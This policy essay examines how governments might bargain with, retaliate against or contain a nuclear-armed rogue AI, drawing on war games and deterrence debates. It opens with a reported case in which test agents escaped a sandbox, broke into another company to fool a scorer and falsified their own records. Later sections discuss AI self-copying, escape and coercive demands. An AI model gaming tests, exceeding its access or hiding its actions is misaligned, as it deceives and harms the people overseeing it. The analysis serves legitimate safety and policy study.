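In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test AI agents' hacking ability in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face recognized in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model had powered the agents or who was running them. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

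OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. While investigating a separate alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework. OpenAI had also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

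The motive took longer to establish. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

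Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. They had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents therefore attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

An investigator who considered only money, espionage or sabotage could miss the real motive for an attack. A government judging what would satisfy a nuclear-armed AI could make the same kind of mistake, because the AI's stated demand might be a step towards something else or might rest on a false belief that nobody had thought to correct.

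The agents' records were also not fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify them, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read the material, though they say these tools are often unreliable.

The case differs greatly from a nuclear strike. The agents made no demands, did not try to frighten anyone and killed no one. No government had to decide whether to concede or retaliate. A missile launch is also much easier to trace than a computer intrusion, and an AI that wanted concessions would have reason to identify itself. On the other hand, the agents' owner cooperated with investigators and shared many of the agents' private reasoning records, help that a government facing a hostile AI might not get. The attack is good evidence that an AI's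 owner and motive can stay unknown for days or weeks, but it is little evidence of how governments would behave when frightened.

### Resolve without a past or a country

Governments usually judge a rival's resolve from what it has done before, what it would lose in a war and what its own public would do to a leader who backed down. An AI making its first nuclear demand has no such record, territory or voters. (The survey experiments on automated launch avoided this difficulty, since the computer acted for a known leader.)

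Officials could argue either way about whether the AI would strike again. An AI with no cities to lose might seem willing to keep firing. But it would need electricity, computers and perhaps human helpers, all of which it could lose in a nuclear war, so it might be bluffing. It might also have used its only working weapon, as Israel would have done had it carried out a nuclear demonstration in 1967.

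A nuclear strike could prove an AI's resolve and still fail to coerce. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a confrontation in which human authorities either trust an AI of broadly human ability or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI does at least as well by fighting as by cooperating, the only stable outcome is that the humans try to shut it down and it fights. The humans would infer from a nuclear strike that the AI had judged fighting to be at least as good as cooperating, and they would conclude that they should attack it.

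This result comes from a simplified game that leaves out bargaining. A demand gives governments a third choice, so the model probably makes conflict look more certain than it would be.

### Could an AI promise to stop?

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. In the standard bargaining model of war, they fight anyway if they misjudge each other's strength or aims, or cannot trust each other to keep a settlement. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems would be especially likely between humans and AI. People struggle to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

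Changes in relative power make promises harder to trust. Suppose the AI promises to stop attacking if governments leave it running, but it is becoming more capable every month. It may intend to keep the promise today and have no reason to keep it next year. Governments that expect this would rather fight now, while they are stronger. The AI would have a similar reason to distrust governments, because they could switch it off once it had given up its weapons.

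Governments might also not know who was making the promise. A system that runs as many copies may be unable to bind all of them, or a later version of itself. Of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board at OpenAI, about 500 did not join the attack. The agents did develop signals such as HOLD and VETO to coordinate their work, so a group of agents may have some discipline, but an outsider would struggle to tell how much.

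A more intelligent sender would not necessarily solve this. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives several reasons why capable agents can still fail to reach a deal, including incompatible ideas of fairness and threats that each side commits to before knowing what the other has done.

The two sides could try to trade in small steps, for example with the AI handing over one warhead for each month that governments let it run undisturbed. Governments could confirm that they had received a warhead, but could not easily verify how many were left or whether the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

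### What yielding would cost

The risk of conceding depends on the demand. A government could safely enough postpone a shutdown for a week. But an AI trying to survive would probably ask for computing power, electricity or freedom from inspection, and each of these would strengthen it for its next demand. Granting them would therefore be more dangerous than agreeing to halt an army where it stands.

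Several governments might also have to comply together. If the AI ran on computers in five countries and wanted all five to leave it alone, one refusal could undo the concessions of the other four. Giving way would encourage imitators too, including people pretending to be an AI. But it would not give a rival state the territory or prestige that state would have won by making the same threat itself.

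### Three kinds of sender

In the earlier worked example, the sender was either resolved or irresolute, and yielding stopped the harm. If the sender were an AI, governments would also have to consider that yielding might achieve nothing. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

Governments think that the sender is a bargainer, which will stop if they comply, with probability 0.4. With probability 0.3 it is a hostile system that will attack whatever they concede. With probability 0.3 the strike is an error or the work of an impostor, and meeting the AI's supposed demand would change nothing. A bargainer has a 0.2 chance of striking, a hostile system 0.4, and an error or impostor 0.2. The total chance of a strike is

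(0.4 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.26.

After a strike, the chance of a bargainer is therefore 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.31. The chance of a hostile system is 0.46, and that of an error or impostor is 0.23. Because a hostile system is more likely than a bargainer to fire, the strike lowers the chance that yielding will help from 0.40 to 0.31, whereas in the original example it made yielding more attractive.

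This example uses the same losses as before. A government that yields loses 20, while one that refuses a bargainer has a 0.5 chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 50. If the chance that the AI is a bargainer is 0.31, yielding prevents an expected loss of 0.31 × 50, or 15.5. That is less than the 20 lost by yielding, so governments should resist. They should yield only if the chance of a bargainer exceeds 0.40.

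| Assumption | Bargainer | Hostile system | Error or impostor | Expected saving from yielding, which costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 15: resist |
| Governments rule out an error or impostor | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 20: evenly balanced |
| A bargainer strikes with probability 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 24: yield |
| A hostile system fires a single shot with probability 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 24: yield |
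| A hostile system fires a single shot with probability 0.1, and governments rule out an error or impostor | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 36: yield |

Knowing for certain who launched the strike would only return governments to being undecided. Their response depends most on how often they assume a hostile system would fire just once. If such a system would normally either launch everything or stay hidden, a single shot suggests an attacker that wants to bargain, and the answer changes from resisting to bargaining. If it might fire once to see how governments reacted, or to extract computing power before a larger attack, the shot is a reason to resist.

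Higher stakes do not settle the matter either. If defying a bargainer carried an expected loss of 500, yielding would reduce expected losses by about 154 and seem the better choice. But a concession could also make a hostile system more destructive. If conceding added 400 to the damage such a system later did, the expected loss from yielding would be 20 + (0.46 × 400), or about 205, and governments should again resist.

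### What players did in exercises

The most relevant published exercise comes from RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions, held over two months from the spring of 2025, in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. About a third of the 50 players were current or former American officials, and the rest were mostly analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and utilities, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading around the world, with unknown motives.

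Before the players knew who was responsible, their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they wanted to work with Beijing at once to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible. The possibility of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive measures, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants from a demonstration strike.

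After learning that an AI was responsible, players in all four sessions wanted to attack it but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four groups said cooperation with China would be vital and wanted a back channel set up in advance. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

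The game is evidence of how some informed Americans approach such a crisis, but it does not test coercion because the AI never communicated, so the players had no demand to accept or refuse. The organizers also told the players who was responsible, and working that out would have been the hardest part of the problem.

Other exercises add little about what governments would decide. An April 2025 exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) put players in charge of American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference. The institute published no account of their moves, though one participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *AI National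 Security Scenarios*, based on a day of exercises with Canada's Privy Council Office that spring, urges governments to assess the most difficult possibilities immediately.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game based on a forecast of rapid AI progress, in which the essay's author played the rogue AI. Having a person play the AI would be useful for testing threats and promises, since that person would have to decide whether to carry them out. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of simulations, but no published one seems to include an AI that fires a nuclear weapon and then bargains.

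### The case that governments would give way

An AI that wanted only destruction would do better to fire all its weapons before anyone could find them, so a government could take a single strike with a clear demand as a sign that the AI wanted something the government could grant. If the demand was small and the next target might be a city, a leader would struggle to justify refusing. Governments would also have no enemy population or capital city to threaten in return.

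Governments that gave in could tell themselves they were buying time. They might leave the AI running, search for its weapons and break the agreement once they found them. An AI able to seize nuclear weapons would presumably expect this, so it might demand something governments could not take back. Still, a cabinet can accept a temporary concession more easily than surrender, and leaders may find it less humiliating to give way to a machine than to a rival state.

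The AI also would not have to persuade everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two AI systems that announce they are taking over. Fewer than half of humanity accept them as a government, and those people and the AI systems win a war against the rest. The story is invented, but it shows a real weakness in the expectation that a common enemy unites people. An AI could offer governments separate deals, and those most exposed to its weapons would be the most tempted.

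### The case that it would unite them

In an ordinary nuclear crisis, some states expect to gain, or at least to lose little, when a rival gives way. They would have much less reason to stand aside if a nuclear-armed AI were threatening the rival and could threaten them next. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers the security of every state. The AI could use anything one government conceded against the others, so they would press that government not to concede. Governments could also share intelligence and shut down networks together without settling their other disputes.

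RAND's game gives this argument some support, since all four groups of players wanted China's help. But the players were mostly American, and the game did not test whether Beijing would agree. The players also wanted to deter opportunists, which suggests that they did not expect every state to cooperate.

The same argument could also turn states against each other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to threaten sabotage, and possibly physical attacks on data centres, when a rival's AI project frightens them. After a nuclear explosion, a government that blamed another country's recklessness might bomb that country's data centres to stop the AI, and the bombed country would see this as an attack by a state.

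Once governments agreed that an AI had fired, they would probably be more likely to unite against it than to make lasting concessions. They would find it hard to trust any promise by the AI to stop, and its most likely demands would make it stronger. Small, temporary concessions are also plausible, and governments could make them while preparing an attack. This judgement rests on theory and a few exercises, and it would be considerably weaker if the AI had a credible way to give up its weapons. The greater danger may come in the days before governments agree on who fired, when some could already be preparing for war with the wrong opponent.

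## What retaliation against a nuclear-armed AI could target

Suppose governments have agreed that an AI fired the warning shot, which may be the hardest step. If a state had fired it, they could retaliate against that state's forces, leaders or cities. An AI has no population or homeland, so anything governments hit would belong to some person, company or country.

Governments retaliate to punish an attacker, to disarm it or to protect their own reputation. Punishment is unreliable against an AI, because governments might misjudge what it values, and a system with several copies may lose little when one of them goes. (Revenge would be hard to take on a computer program.)

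Disarming the AI makes much more sense, because it works whatever the AI values.

A reputation for retaliating matters mainly because of its effect on other governments and imitators. A government that did not retaliate for an AI's nuclear strike might worry that a rival state would expect to go unpunished too. But it could also show resolve by refusing the AI's demand and taking back the weapons. Retaliation meant to protect a reputation can easily hit a bystander, as it did Belarus in the Obama-era war game.

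### The possible targets

The AI's remaining weapons are the most useful target, since recovering or destroying them ends the nuclear threat even if the AI keeps running. They would probably be on the bases or submarines of the state that built them, and that state could recover them with the least violence. If crews were obeying forged orders, for example, a trusted officer might persuade them to stop. An outside government would have to attack a base with people in it. Conventional bombs could scatter plutonium, and destroying a hardened silo might take a nuclear explosion near the ground, which would spread fallout downwind.

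Destroying the data centres would stop the AI if it ran nowhere else, but it would also kill staff and cut off hospitals, banks and other users of the same machines. Many of the largest data centres are in the United States and China, so an American president's best target might be in Virginia, where the government could have the power turned off instead.

Cutting power and networks across a wide area could disable copies of the AI that nobody had located. But large data centres, unlike most homes, have backup generators, so civilians would probably lose power first. Grids and cables also cross borders, so an attack in one country could black out its neighbours. Russia's long campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply shows how hard it is to shut down a whole grid by bombing.

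Human collaborators are the only target with ordinary reasons to fear punishment. An AI that cannot move a warhead or repair a generator needs people to do it. The authorities can arrest them, freeze their money or offer a pardon in return for information, with little harm to bystanders. But some helpers might not know whom they were working for, and others might be acting under threat, so killing them would often be unjust as well as wasteful. If the collaborator was a government that had made its own deal with the AI, retaliation would mean war.

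### Hitting another nuclear power's territory

On Chinese radar, a missile aimed at a data centre in China would look like an attack on the country itself. Chinese officers would have minutes to decide what it was, and they could not tell from radar what the attacker intended.

A strike on a seized arsenal is even more dangerous, because it would destroy part of the owner's nuclear deterrent. The owner would be weaker against its rivals afterwards, even if it believed that the strike was aimed only at the AI. Russia already lists such attacks among its grounds for nuclear use.

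The host state's consent would change this more than anything else. The host could evacuate the area and tell its own warning crews what to expect. Other nuclear powers would still need to be told about the strike, but they would be more likely to believe two governments than one. A consenting host might also be able to use its own troops or engineers instead of a foreign missile.

Warning a government without getting its consent would help less. Russia's warning before the 2024 Oreshnik launch reassured Washington, but that missile was not heading for the United States. A government told that missiles are heading for its own territory has only the sender's word that they will hit nothing but a data centre, and a rival planning a disarming attack could send the same message.

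The notice might also reach the AI. Smith and colleagues report that players in a RAND exercise expected a rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The players wanted a secure way to talk to companies and other governments, but setting one up during the crisis would be difficult.

### The problem of copies

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI loose on the internet could copy itself across scattered data centres. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 20 sites each hold a copy, and that an attacker destroys each site with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

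1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64,

or 64 per cent. With five sites it would be 23 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent with 20 sites, the attacker would have to destroy each one with a probability of about 0.997.

This assumes that the attacker knows about every site. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an undiscovered site exists, the chance of survival rises to 75 per cent. Even perfect strikes on the 20 known sites would leave it at 30 per cent.

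However, a surviving copy is a nuclear threat only if it has suitable computers to run on and some means of controlling the warheads. Once governments had recovered the weapons, they could spend months looking for the last copy, but destroying 19 data centres and leaving the weapons in place might achieve very little.

### A strike that leaves some weapons

An AI that wants concessions has reason to hold its remaining weapons back, because its threat depends on them. Once governments start destroying those weapons, it has reason to fire the rest before it loses them. An attack on its data centres could also trigger a launch, because the AI might have arranged for another copy or a human helper to fire if it went silent.

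Another invented example shows how this could make a partial strike worse than none. The AI has ten weapons left. If governments leave it alone, there is a 0.1 chance that it will fire all ten, so the expected number of explosions is one. If they strike, each weapon is destroyed with probability 0.8 and the AI fires the survivors, which raises the expected number to two. The strike would have to destroy more than 90 per cent of the weapons on average to bring the expected number below one.

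If governments thought the AI was 50 per cent likely to fire everything anyway, the same strike would reduce the expected number from five to two. The case for striking therefore depends heavily on whether the AI is a bargainer or a hostile system, and governments could not be sure which from a single warning shot.

### RAND's assessment of drastic options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world. He assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic danger to humanity and the American government, which is a more extreme case than an AI that has a few warheads and makes a demand. He deliberately leaves out local measures and any attempt to deter, coerce or persuade the AI.

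The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which nuclear explosions in space damage electronics and power systems on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To answer a single nuclear explosion this way, governments would need roughly 50 to 100 of their own to cover the mainland United States, or about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Vermeer derived these rough figures from a 2010 study of the American power grid.

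Nobody can be sure that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would stop the AI. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded, while power lines are exposed. The attack could therefore knock out the electricity and communications people need to fight the AI while leaving many of its machines working. According to *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explosions at even higher altitudes can also damage or destroy satellites, possibly including those that detect missile launches.

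Vermeer writes that the operation would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike unless other countries had credible reassurance beforehand. He expects it would invite nuclear retaliation from adversaries and even partners. He suggests governments that can identify particular sites might instead cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting traffic routing, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and the physical connections. Of these, the United States has the most influence over the address system, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But a capable AI could probably get around this by using the numerical addresses directly. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange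 points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, and he thinks disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible.

Even a partial shutdown of the internet would seriously harm finance, public safety and industry. It would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organize the removal without the internet.

The last option is to use specialized AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI" would find copies of it and delete them. The hunters could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computers. However, developers might be unable to control a program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown,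 but highly speculative.

He concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, which makes preventing a crisis more important, and that governments should plan joint responses before one occurs. The case against the pulse is the strongest part of his assessment because it holds even if the physical effects are greater than he expects. A more effective pulse would also do more damage to other nuclear powers and give them more reason to retaliate.

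### Sabotaging AI projects in advance

Hendrycks and colleagues would have states act much earlier. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each major power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that could give one country complete dominance or escape human control. States would start with spying and covert interference and, if that failed, could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary".

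Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal is meant to deter governments. A government that expects to lose its AI project has a reason to slow down or accept inspections, but the threat comes too late once the system exists and has seized warheads. Some of the preparations they recommend would still be useful. If companies built data centres far from cities, an attack on one would kill fewer people. Joint off-switches could settle the question of consent in advance.

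Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that threats to attack a rival's AI project would be credible. An attack would risk war, possibly nuclear war, and might gain little, because the rival could rebuild the data centre or move the work elsewhere. It is also not obvious when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a government should punish when a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator attacks it.

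Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the proposal is about pre-emption, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution. States would disrupt a project because they thought it dangerous, whether or not it had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja name one development that would clearly justify disruption, a large fleet of AI systems building the next generation without human involvement.

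This is a fair answer for projects that states are still building, but it does not cover how to respond to an AI that has already fired. It also requires governments to know a lot about each other's research, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the original proposal understates how hard this is. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early, but say that any race to build such systems carries this danger. They also report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat might not deter a determined government. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a government would at least have to spend money protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions.

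### Retaliation, containment and delay

| Response | What it could achieve | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full retaliation | Very little, since the AI has no cities or national forces | Mass deaths in a country that had lost control of its weapons, and probably general nuclear war |
| Limited reply | Removal of the remaining weapons, if governments know where all of them are | The AI fires any that survive, or the host state retaliates |
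| Containment | Separation of the AI from weapons, computers and helpers, mostly by the states that own them | Slow and incomplete, and dependent on rivals' cooperation |
| Delay | Time to find the weapons, negotiate and check who fired | The AI spreads, gains more weapons or fires again |

Containment looks like the best first response. It serves the one purpose of retaliation that clearly applies to an AI, and governments can begin before they are sure who fired. In RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues found that players would take several steps regardless of who was responsible, including isolating suspect data centres, strengthening the defences of military communications, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. If a government took these steps against an AI and later discovered that a human was responsible, it would have lost little.

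The players also doubted that Washington could shut down the right systems quickly, and said it would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make the related argument that the United States should build resilience and keep its leaders' options open throughout the transition to advanced AI.

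Delay alone is riskier after a single strike by an AI than after one by a state. A state's arsenal does not grow much in a week, but an AI running at five sites might copy itself to 15 more, which in the earlier example raises its chance of surviving an attack from 23 to 64 per cent. Governments would do better to isolate computers and guard their other weapons while they talked.

A limited strike would be easier to justify if the AI was about to fire again, governments knew where all its weapons were, and the host state consented to the strike but could not reach the weapons itself. Conventional weapons would then be preferable wherever they could destroy the targets, because another nuclear explosion would make it harder to convince everyone else that the attack was over.
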